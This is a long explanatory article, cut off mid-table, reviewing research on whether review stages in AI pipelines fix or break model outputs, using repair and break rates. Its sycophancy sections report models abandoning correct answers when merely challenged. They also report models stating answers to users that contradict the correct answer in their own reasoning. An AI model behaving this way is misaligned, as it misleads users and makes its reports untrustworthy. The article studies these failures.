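# AI pipelines with separate review stages: do fresh contexts, different models and deterministic checks catch what self-review misses?

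## What a review stage does and when it helps

A review stage is a step in an AI pipeline that checks a model's output for errors before anyone relies on it. For example, a programmer asks a language model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes code that sorts the list and returns the middle entry. A second model call reviews the code and reports that the function returns only one of the two middle values when a list has an even number of entries, and that it mishandles negative numbers. A third call rewrites the code to address both complaints. The first complaint is correct, and the rewrite fixes the error. The second is a false alarm, and if the rewrite responds by stripping the minus signs, the function now fails on lists that it used to handle.

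The generator is the model call that writes the code, the reviewer is whatever judges the code, and the reviser is the call that rewrites it. One model can fill all three roles. Many systems combine review and revision in a single prompt that tells the model to check its answer and correct any mistakes, while others separate them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, instructs the reviewer to look for demonstrable errors of fact or logic without assuming the answer is right or wrong, and not to write a new answer.

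### Five kinds of reviewer

In same-session self-review, the generator checks its output in the conversation that produced it. Fresh-context review uses the same model in a new session, without that conversation. Cross-model review gives the output to a different model, normally also in a new session. A trained critic is a model trained specifically to find errors or to write critiques that lead to repairs. A deterministic check is a program, such as a compiler, a test suite or a proof checker, that applies a fixed rule and returns the same verdict on the same input.

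| Reviewer | Earlier conversation | Original request | Output | Execution results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session self-review | yes | yes | yes | if the pipeline supplies them |
| Fresh-context review | no | designer's choice | yes | if the pipeline supplies them |
| Cross-model review | normally no | designer's choice | yes | if the pipeline supplies them |
| Trained critic | normally no | designer's choice | yes | if the pipeline supplies them |
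| Deterministic check | no | only what someone wrote into the tests or specification | yes | produces them |

A reviewer that doesn't see the original request can judge the work only on its own merits, so it can't notice that a flawless function solves the wrong problem. Withholding the request can also make reviewers harder to compare. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, showed some new-session reviewers the request along with the output and others the output alone. The main fresh-context reviewer saw only the output, while the same-session reviewer had the whole conversation, so a gap between their scores could come from the new session or from the missing request.

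### Detecting, locating and repairing

To correct a wrong output, the reviewer must detect that something is wrong and locate the fault, and the reviser must then repair it.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could find errors and whether they could fix them. They collected step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, labelled the first wrong step in each, and asked five models to find it. GPT-4 did best, succeeding 53% of the time. The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the error and let it redo the solution from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when PaLM 2 restarted from a random step. Those models are now out of date, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors*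 (2025) reports that later models still struggled to find the first wrong step in a maths solution, even when given the reference solution.

A model can fix errors that it fails to identify. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested models on 500 grade-school maths problems. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 15 of its 148 wrong answers as wrong, yet repaired 43 when the prompt asked it to check and correct them. GPT-3.5 identified 137 of 168 and repaired 45, a slightly lower share. Apparently a reviser can reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without diagnosing the error. The study is small and its models were already old. It tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that labelled every answer wrong would have scored 100%. The paper also claims that hints about the error's location hurt every model, but its own figures show an exception. Hints that the models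 had generated themselves lowered repairs for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, while DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30.

A pipeline can use the verdict from a review stage to revise an output, choose among several outputs, or block the release of an output that fails. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists revising, resampling and backtracking to an earlier step as responses to a failed check. It adds that even with a good verifier, the system still needs sound rules for deciding which step to return to and which version to keep.

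Choosing cannot produce a right answer that none of the candidates contains, and the choice can also depend on the order of the candidates. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, had a model pick one of four candidate answers. It picked the first in the list 79% of the time, and after a reshuffle it picked whichever answer was then first 68% of the time. Blocking cannot make the text worse because it leaves the text unchanged, but a false alarm withholds good work and someone has to deal with the result.

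### Scoring a reviewer

Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real errors. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low.

Reviewers' F1 scores are hard to compare across experiments with different generators, because F1 depends on how many outputs are wrong as well as on the reviewer. In an invented example, a reviewer flags 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If the generator gets 80 of 100 outputs right, the reviewer flags 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 60%. If a better generator gets 90 right, the same reviewer flags 6 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones. Recall is still 60%, but precision drops to 40% and F1 to 48%.

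The share of correct verdicts is no better as a summary. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports recall alongside specificity (the share of right answers that the reviewer lets pass) because overall verification accuracy hid the trade-off between them. The models failed to recognise right answers and then made them wrong.

Longer outputs are scored error by error, so the experimenter needs an answer key. Song's key listed five deliberately inserted errors for each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A scoring rule compared each reported error with the key by location and shared keywords. This kind of scoring counts a real error that isn't in the key as a false alarm.

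### Repairs against breaks

What matters for revision is what happens to the outputs. Let p be the generator's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. The repair rate r is the share of wrong outputs that the review stage turns into right ones, and the break rate b is the share of right outputs that it turns into wrong ones. Only those two flows change accuracy, so

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pb.

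The change is positive as long as p is below r/(r + b). *The Calibration Floor* (2026) relates this to detection by splitting each rate into two factors. The repair rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, times the share of those that the reviser fixes. The break rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer flags, times the share of those that the reviser spoils. If the reviser fixes half of the flagged wrong outputs and spoils half of the flagged right ones, the invented reviewer above gives r = 0.30 and b = 0.05, so break-even is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%.

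| Right before review, of 100 | Repaired | Broken | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 2.5 | 62.5 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 82 |
| 90 | 3 | 4.5 | 88.5 |
| 95 | 1.5 | 4.75 | 91.75 |

The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any step scored before and after on the same tasks by the same rule. Several researchers have arrived at it. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes accuracy after review as a weighted sum of the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers fixed. Reitich applies the formula to any model call that changes an answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a paper on comparing multi-agent systems at equal resources, derives it in Proposition 3.2 for rounds of communication between agents with constant transition rates.

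The same reviewer can thus help a weak generator and harm a strong one, because a strong generator leaves few errors to repair and many right answers to break. Reitich points out that at 75% accuracy, the repair rate has to be three times the break rate to keep accuracy from falling. At 95% accuracy it has to be nineteen times as high, so a break rate of 5% would require a repair rate of 95%. Tyen and colleagues calculated from their own data that their correction method would raise a generator's accuracy on one task from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower a 99% accurate generator to 92.8%. The break rate in that calculation is based on only 45 right answers.

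Measured results follow the pattern. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, Yang and colleagues found that self-review raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%, even though GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones (3.2% against 8.3%). Newer models can lose accuracy too. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B on yes/no reading questions. That model corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but at those rates self-review lowers accuracy if the model starts above about 87%, and it started at 89%. In total, it corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159. A model with high initial accuracy can still improve. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Llama 3 70B started at 90.7% on GSM8K and gained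 two points, because it corrected 48% of its wrong answers and spoiled under 3% of its right ones.

When self-correction turns a right answer into a wrong one, the model has often first found fault with something correct. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, tracked five models that answer without extended reasoning. Self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233, and about 70% of the changes from right to wrong began with this kind of mistaken criticism. The loss was largest on easy questions (2.6%) and smallest on hard ones (1.1%), as one would expect if most of the right answers were to easy questions.

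Net accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers a review repairs or how many right ones it breaks. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again with a Mistral model's worked solution in its prompt. Llama repaired 32 answers and broke 114, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 and broke 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Nobody can work out such counts from published totals alone. In a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues, self-correction took GPT-4 from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183, and Reitich shows that this drop is consistent with anywhere from 8 to 17 breaks.

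A large gain can also hide new errors. In Zhang's tests, Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K but changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The gain itself is somewhat suspect because the model started at 17.4%, far below the 71.0% that Yang and colleagues recorded for its predecessor. Some of its "wrong" first answers may have been correct but in a format the scoring program could not read. *The Calibration Floor* separates gains in content from gains in format for this reason.

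Both rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. Yang and colleagues compared a prompt that repeated the question with one that urged Llama 3 8B to look for errors. Averaged over three benchmarks, the repair rate was 29% with the first prompt and 49% with the second, while the break rate rose from 9% to 32%. On those averages, the accuracy at which revision breaks even falls from about 76% to about 60%. Adding material to the reviser's prompt can also raise the break rate. Reitich had a model revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, once with only the program to work from and once with a second model's contribution added. Revision broke 28 programs without the contribution and 100 with it.

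If r and b stay constant, each round of review moves accuracy closer to r/(r + b), whether it starts above or below that value. With the rates in the example, a generator's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and then 83.3%, or falls from 90% to 88.5% and then 87.5%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this convergence for a population of agents, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same limit for single questions. Constant rates are a strong assumption over many rounds, because the errors that survive a first review are presumably the harder ones.

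The same verdicts can be useful when the pipeline uses them to block outputs instead of revising them. If 90 of 100 outputs are right, the hypothetical reviewer flags 6 wrong outputs and 9 right ones. Revising the flagged outputs reduces the number of right outputs from 90 to 88.5. Blocking them leaves 85 outputs to release, of which 81 (95%) are right, but someone has to handle the other 15, most of which are right. Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong output does compared with a missing one.

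### What a second look costs

Review always takes extra compute, because the reviewer processes the output again and a reviser then generates a new one. The three calls in the median example could instead have produced three independent attempts. Self-consistency uses calls this way, sampling several independent answers from one model and taking the most common. It suits questions with short answers that a program can compare, but is awkward for a function, which a model can write correctly in many ways.

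Pipelines can also combine the two. The method in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) revises each of several answers and then takes a vote. A reviser that breaks more individual answers than it fixes does not necessarily make the final result less accurate. For all these designs, a gain over one unreviewed answer does not show whether using the same compute to generate more samples would have helped more.

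## Self-review in the same session

The easiest reviewer to set up is the model that generated the answer. After it answers a question, it is prompted in the same conversation to review its answer, then prompted again to write a new answer using the review. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction because the model gets no test results, search results or outside opinions along the way.

Self-review looked promising in 2023, when Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, a method in which one model alternates between criticising and rewriting its draft, without additional training. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints results in which Self-Refine raised GPT-4's score from 25.4 to 74.6 on writing dialogue replies, from 3.8 to 36.2 on reversing the sentiment of a text, and from 27.3 to 36.0 on optimising code. The dialogue and sentiment scores record which version judges preferred,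 so they measure taste more than correctness. Self-Refine's gains on reasoning tasks were smaller, though other teams reported gains on reasoning too. Kim and colleagues' RCI method improved results by about 7% on GSM8K and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

### The 2023 case against it

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such gains remain when the model isn't told whether its answer is right. The tests used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and the models had to answer them from memory. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 questions from GSM8K and 1,221 from CommonSenseQA, while the other models answered 200 from each. The HotpotQA set had 100 questions. Each round of self-correction added two model calls, one to review the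 answer and one to answer again.

| Generator and benchmark | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | With stopping at the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
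| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

The last column explains the earlier gains. RCI and a similar method called Reflexion compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the model got it right. The model therefore never revised a right answer, so the break rate had to be zero and any repair raised accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, even random guessing would look like self-correction under this rule. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so trying two of the remaining four after each wrong answer would repair half of the errors and lift GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%. Its actual score with the answer key was 89.7%.

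Without the answer key, the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time over two rounds. It changed roughly 330 answers and ended with about 16 fewer correct answers overall. On CommonSenseQA, it lost half its accuracy in one round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which often seem somewhat relevant. For example, when asked what a thrust with a sharp sword would result in, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound". When told to find problems with that answer, it reasoned that fencers use blunted swords and switched to "competition".

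That review prompt implies that the answer has problems, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. The best one asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. With that prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. Llama 2's accuracy still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% in two rounds. The large losses therefore came from weaker models and leading prompts, and the fairer conclusion for GPT-4 Turbo is that self-review did not help.

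The researchers made two further comparisons. The first was between self-consistency and multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.2% after one round of debate (six responses) and 83.0% after two rounds (nine responses). Self-consistency scored 85.3% with six responses and 88.2% with nine. Debate did better than a single response (76.7%), but apparently because it pools several attempts. Self-consistency's lead would presumably have been larger at equal token counts, since copies in a debate also have to process each other's answers.

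The second comparison was between self-correction and a better first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model has to write text that uses all of 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt did not make clear that every word had to appear, but the review prompt did, through a question about which words were missing. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised the share of words covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. Asking for all the words in the first prompt gave 81.8%, which self-correction then lowered to 75.1%.

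Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. They accepted that a model may be able to judge whether a reply is inappropriate or in the wrong style, and that tests, search engines and calculators give it real feedback to use when revising. Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar view of the field in a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, they argued that impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations had led many papers to overstate how well self-correction works.

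### Finding the mistake is the harder step

Experiments by Tyen and colleagues suggest that self-review failed mainly because models could not find their errors. Across the five tasks, PaLM 2 located the first error in its own solutions (or correctly reported that there was none) at most 25% of the time. People without special expertise found the errors easily and almost always agreed with one another.

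When the researchers asked a model about each step separately instead of about the whole solution, it found more of the real mistakes but also objected more often to error-free solutions. This is probably because each extra question is another chance for a false alarm.

Knowing the error's location led to more repairs and also protected right answers. Redoing a solution from the true error spoiled 0% to 11% of the answers that were already right, compared with 7% to 16% when restarting from a random step. In simulations with reviewers of varying accuracy, the damage to right answers levelled off once the reviewer was correct about 65% of the time. None of the five models came near that accuracy overall. A small classifier, tested on each task after training on the others, beat the prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy never exceeded 38%.

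### What a bare challenge does

A review prompt tells the model to look for errors, but it may also suggest that there is one. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) isolated the second effect in *Are You Sure?* with their FlipFlop experiment. A model answers a classification question, a simulated user replies with something like "Are you sure?", and the model either confirms its answer or changes it. The user's reply contains no information about the answer. They ran 67,640 of these conversations with ten models on seven tasks.

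All ten models became less accurate. On average they changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy. Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes carried some information about correctness, but not enough to prevent the loss. GPT-4, for example, fell 6.4 points from about 88%. It changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, but it had so many more right answers that its accuracy would have fallen even if every wrong answer it changed had become right.

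The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you sure?" lowered scores by 8 points on average, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 23. A model that was only re-examining the question should respond to both in much the same way. Laban and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that the model shifts towards what the user seems to believe.

### Prompted self-review on newer models

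The generators discussed so far all date from 2023 or earlier. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that the earlier finding no longer holds in general. Self-review now clearly helps on problems whose answers are easy to check, but it does little for open-ended expert work. It also still makes some models' answers worse when the models are merely challenged.

The best evidence of improvement comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, which tested five models on tasks chosen because a second look might help. One was SAT, which involves finding true or false values that make a logical formula true. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking a proposed set takes one pass through the formula. The others were BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an expert-level test. The table gives the results for two models,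 with repair and break rates calculated from the published shares of changed answers.

| Task | Generator | Before | After | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 73% | 0% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| BBEH, open answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8 | 31.9 | 14% | 24% |
| BBEH, open answers | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.9 | 82.3 | 9% | 0.5% |
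| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 20% | 38% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0 | 85.1 | 25% | 3.5% |
| HLE, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 12% | 77% |
| HLE, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, self-review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average across the five models, reversing the 2023 result. The HLE gains look less impressive when split into repairs and breaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about three-quarters of its right answers there to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose only because it had so few right answers to lose. Neither HLE gain in the table is statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro's small gain on BBEH is more interesting because it started above 80%, where a break rate like Claude Haiku's would have sharply lowered its accuracy.

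Checkability seems to matter within BBEH too. Two other language models rated how easily answers to each subtask can be verified, and subtasks with higher ratings gained more from self-review (a rank correlation of 0.65). Subtasks that scored low on both verifiability and reasoning, such as recommending films, did not improve or got worse. *MatSciBench* offers an explanation: checking a materials science solution takes nearly the same knowledge and numerical care as solving the problem, so a model that lacked the knowledge the first time still lacks it during the review.

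The same paper also tested word games, where reviewing an answer means comparing strategies. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue for several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved. These experiments don't show that review was the best use of the extra calls, because the researchers left the comparison with self-consistency to future work.

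Self-review produces much smaller gains on open-ended work. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and mathematics, with some problems requiring essays. A separate model, GPT-4.1, graded every answer against a checklist of about ten items. Each model could revise its answer over up to five turns and decided when to stop. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% after revising, a gain of 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. Changes for the commercial reasoning models ranged from −0.8 to +2.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.8 points on these problems, although it did improve its answers to competition maths questions.

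Lee and colleagues also ran a version in which they told the model after each turn which checklist items it had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 then gained almost 80 points and reached 98.4%. Tyen and colleagues similarly found that models can correct errors once they are told what to correct. However, Lee and colleagues built most of the checklists from reference answers, so some items may contain information that was not in the question. For example, telling a model that it omitted a particular legal argument reveals part of the answer. The gap between the two versions therefore overstates how much better error detection alone could improve the results.

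Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gain little from simply being asked again. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B rose from 80.3% to 83.1% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem maths competition, after answering four times. The gain averages less than one problem per attempt at the competition. The method is also not quite same-session review. According to *Scaling Up, Speeding Up* (2025), each new prompt contains the question, the previous answer and a request to answer again, but none of the earlier reasoning.

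The same model did badly when it had to judge its own reasoning explicitly. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ-32B successfully judged its own flawed reasoning in only 17% of 768 cases, compared with 44% when the flawed reasoning came from another model. In a further 15% it used up its thinking budget without reaching a verdict. The two sets contained different errors, so the gap may not be entirely due to which model made them.

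Models now differ widely in how they respond to a challenge that comes without an argument. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro corrected seven wrong answers and changed two right ones to wrong after being asked "Are you sure?", which raised its total of right answers from 169 to 174. Another model in the same test fell from 133 to 67. In *Who Flips?* (2026), when the challenge included an argument for a wrong answer, models gave way more often on moral disputes, security studies and law than on mathematics.

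A model can change its answer without changing its assessment. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) applied repeated pressure to reasoning models and compared the answer in their reasoning with the one they gave the user. In many of the cases where a model changed its answer, its reasoning still contained the original, correct one. In those cases the model had found no error but gave in to the user anyway.

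### The model's verdict as a confidence signal

A pipeline can ask the model whether each of its answers is correct and withhold those with the lowest confidence scores instead of revising them. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five small open models with two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions). After the model chose an answer, Phalod asked it in a new prompt whether that answer was correct and used the probability of the word "True" as the confidence score.

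An extra call is worth making only if it beats signals that are available without it, so Phalod compared its score with two such signals. Both are based on the probability that the model assigns to the words of each option. One averages over the option's length and the other uses the total. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

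| Benchmark | Generator | Averaged probability | Total probability | Model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

Qwen 2.5 7B's verdict on its own answers is useful for science questions. Keeping the half of the answers with the highest confidence by this measure cut the error rate to 12%, compared with 36% using average probability and 15% using total probability. On TruthfulQA, the verdict lowered the error rate in the retained half only from 39% to 35%, while total probability, which needs no extra computation, lowered it to 26%. Phalod suggests that a model may detect a shaky inference but miss a fluent falsehood. That would make sense, since a model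 that has learned a misconception will rely on it again when checking the answer.

The comparison with total probability is imperfect because that method sometimes picks a different answer as well as a different confidence score. The poor result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill is little evidence of how well reasoning models review, because the test measured only the probability of a single word and the model couldn't reason before giving its verdict.

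### Checking before the answer and after it

Reasoning models often check their work before giving an answer, writing things like "wait, let me check that." The review stages above begin after the answer, usually with a prompt that casts doubt on it, so a model that does well at the first kind of checking may not do well at the second.

Models can recover from errors in the middle of an answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into unfinished solutions and let the models continue. All of them corrected some of the mistakes, but success rates fell by an average of 62 points across the models other than DeepSeek-R1, which showed no meaningful drop. A model may also recover without stating the correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in solutions to GSM8K problems.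 In 55% to 78% of cases, models of the R1 family left the error uncorrected in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. They explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%.

However, much of the visible checking changes nothing. *First Try Matters* (2025) tracked how eight reasoning models' candidate answers changed as they worked on maths problems. Over 90% of the later reflections confirmed the existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

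So in a pipeline, a reasoning model has typically done some checking before it gives its first answer. A review then has to catch errors the model missed while working, which may be one reason Gemini 3 Pro gained so little on BBEH. Li proposes a similar "error depth hypothesis", that stronger models make fewer mistakes but find the remaining ones harder to correct. The SAT results are an exception, since Gemini 3 Pro corrected every error in its first answers there.

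## The same model reviewing in a fresh context

Fresh-context review can avoid some of the pressures of same-session review. The reviewer has the same knowledge as the generator, but nothing in its prompt suggests that it wrote the text or has already defended it. Testing whether this helps is hard because a new session changes up to four things at once.

One change in a fresh context is the label on the text being reviewed. Chat models read a conversation as a series of turns, each with a label such as "user" or "assistant" (the model). The output is in the assistant's turn in the original session, but the pipeline normally pastes it into the user's turn in a new one. Training may teach a model to continue smoothly from its own text but to evaluate what a user sends. Moving the text could therefore lead the model to make criticisms it otherwise wouldn't, including of correct work.

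A new session also removes the conversation history. Suppose the model in the median example had argued earlier that it could ignore lists with an even number of entries. A reviewer that reads this argument may accept it again, while a fresh reviewer has to work out the even case for itself. But if the user had said that every list would have an odd number of entries, a fresh reviewer would raise a false alarm because it never saw that message.

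A fresh context also shortens the input. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) puts a typical working session at more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a review of the finished text at about 5,000. Long conversations seem to make models less reliable. In research from Microsoft and Salesforce, 15 models did 39% worse on average when they received a task's instructions over several turns instead of all at once, according to finisky's blog summary, *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*. However, that research measured how well models carry out tasks, which may differ from how well they review.

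The designer may also leave the original request out of the reviewer's context. The reviewer then can't check for unmet requirements, but it may be less likely to check only the requirements and miss a mistake that none of them mentions.

An ideal reviewer would lose nothing by seeing this material, since it could ignore whatever didn't help. A fresh context therefore helps only if real models handle the extra material badly.

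### The same error in the user's turn

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether a model's response to the same error depends on whose turn contains it. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's own turn already contains "The answer is 3", after which the model can continue or stop. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. In Tsui's example, the model stopped without correcting the error in its own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when the error came from the user.

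The comparison separates a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. A model that corrects the user's error must know enough to correct the same error in its own turn. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

Accuracy is the share of cases where the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If a model's accuracy is 80% when the error is in the user's turn and 20% when the error is in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Because the measure is a ratio, a model that scores 8% and 2% also has a blind spot of 75%, although it rarely corrects the error in either position.

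Tsui tested 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning on three sets of errors. The easiest set paired trivial questions with obviously wrong answers. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The third used harder maths problems with wrong solutions that language models had actually produced, though not necessarily the models being tested. The table shows average accuracy in percent. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

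| Errors | Cases | In the user's turn | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 286 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K with an inserted mistake | 1,313 | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths, model-written mistakes | 448 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied widely between models. On the GSM8K errors, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.2% when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9% when it was in the model's own turn, a blind spot of 97%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, scored 97.4% and 65.5% on the same errors, a blind spot of 33%.

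Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by a relative 89.3% on average, which would take a blind spot of 64.5% down to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These words contain no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to make most of these corrections.

Tsui traces the failure to training data. In five common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. The typical example contains 30 such words in one large collection of text written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, almost none of them about maths, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the GSM8K errors, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn. The drop in the blind spot slightly overstates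 the improvement, because accuracy also fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's turn.

Another experiment changed the model's internal activations instead of its training or prompt. Tsui measured how the activations differed between errors in the user's turn and errors in the model's own turn, then shifted them towards the user-turn pattern while the model processed an error in its own turn. With a moderate shift, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the GSM8K errors rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the model's representation of the turn affects whether it corrects an error. That representation doesn't explain the whole gap, however, and "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so the word apparently works through a different mechanism.

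*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents, systems in which a model carries out a task in many steps. Models rarely flagged a wrong claim when it appeared as the agent's own thought, but often flagged the identical claim when it was labeled as coming from a user, a tool or the system's memory. They stopped resisting these outside claims when the prompt told them to trust the claims without checking. Telling a fresh reviewer that someone has already verified the earlier steps could presumably have the same effect.

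These results may apply only partly to same-session review. When the error is in the model's own turn in Tsui's test, nobody asks the model to check its work, so it either interrupts itself or carries on. In the self-review experiments of the previous section, the model was asked for a review in a new user message, and that request alone may remove some of the blind spot. The effect also seems to occur mainly in models that answer without extended reasoning. Tsui found small or negative blind spots in reasoning models. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 91.6% with GSM8K errors in its own turn and 88.9% with them in the user's.

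Every case in the test also begins with a wrong answer, so the results don't measure how often models break correct answers. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, self-review prompts that urged models to look for errors increased both repairs and breaks. "Wait" might also cause models to break correct text.

### The model's own uncorrected errors

The 64.5% figure is a poor guide to how many real errors a fresh session would fix. The models could correct most of the planted errors when a user presented them. But a model has already failed once on the problems behind its own errors, and it may lack the knowledge to correct them.

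Tsui tested this on errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui put these errors in the user's turn, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

| Generator | Source of the errors | Errors | Right after the move to the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | maths reasoning | 198 | 6.1% |
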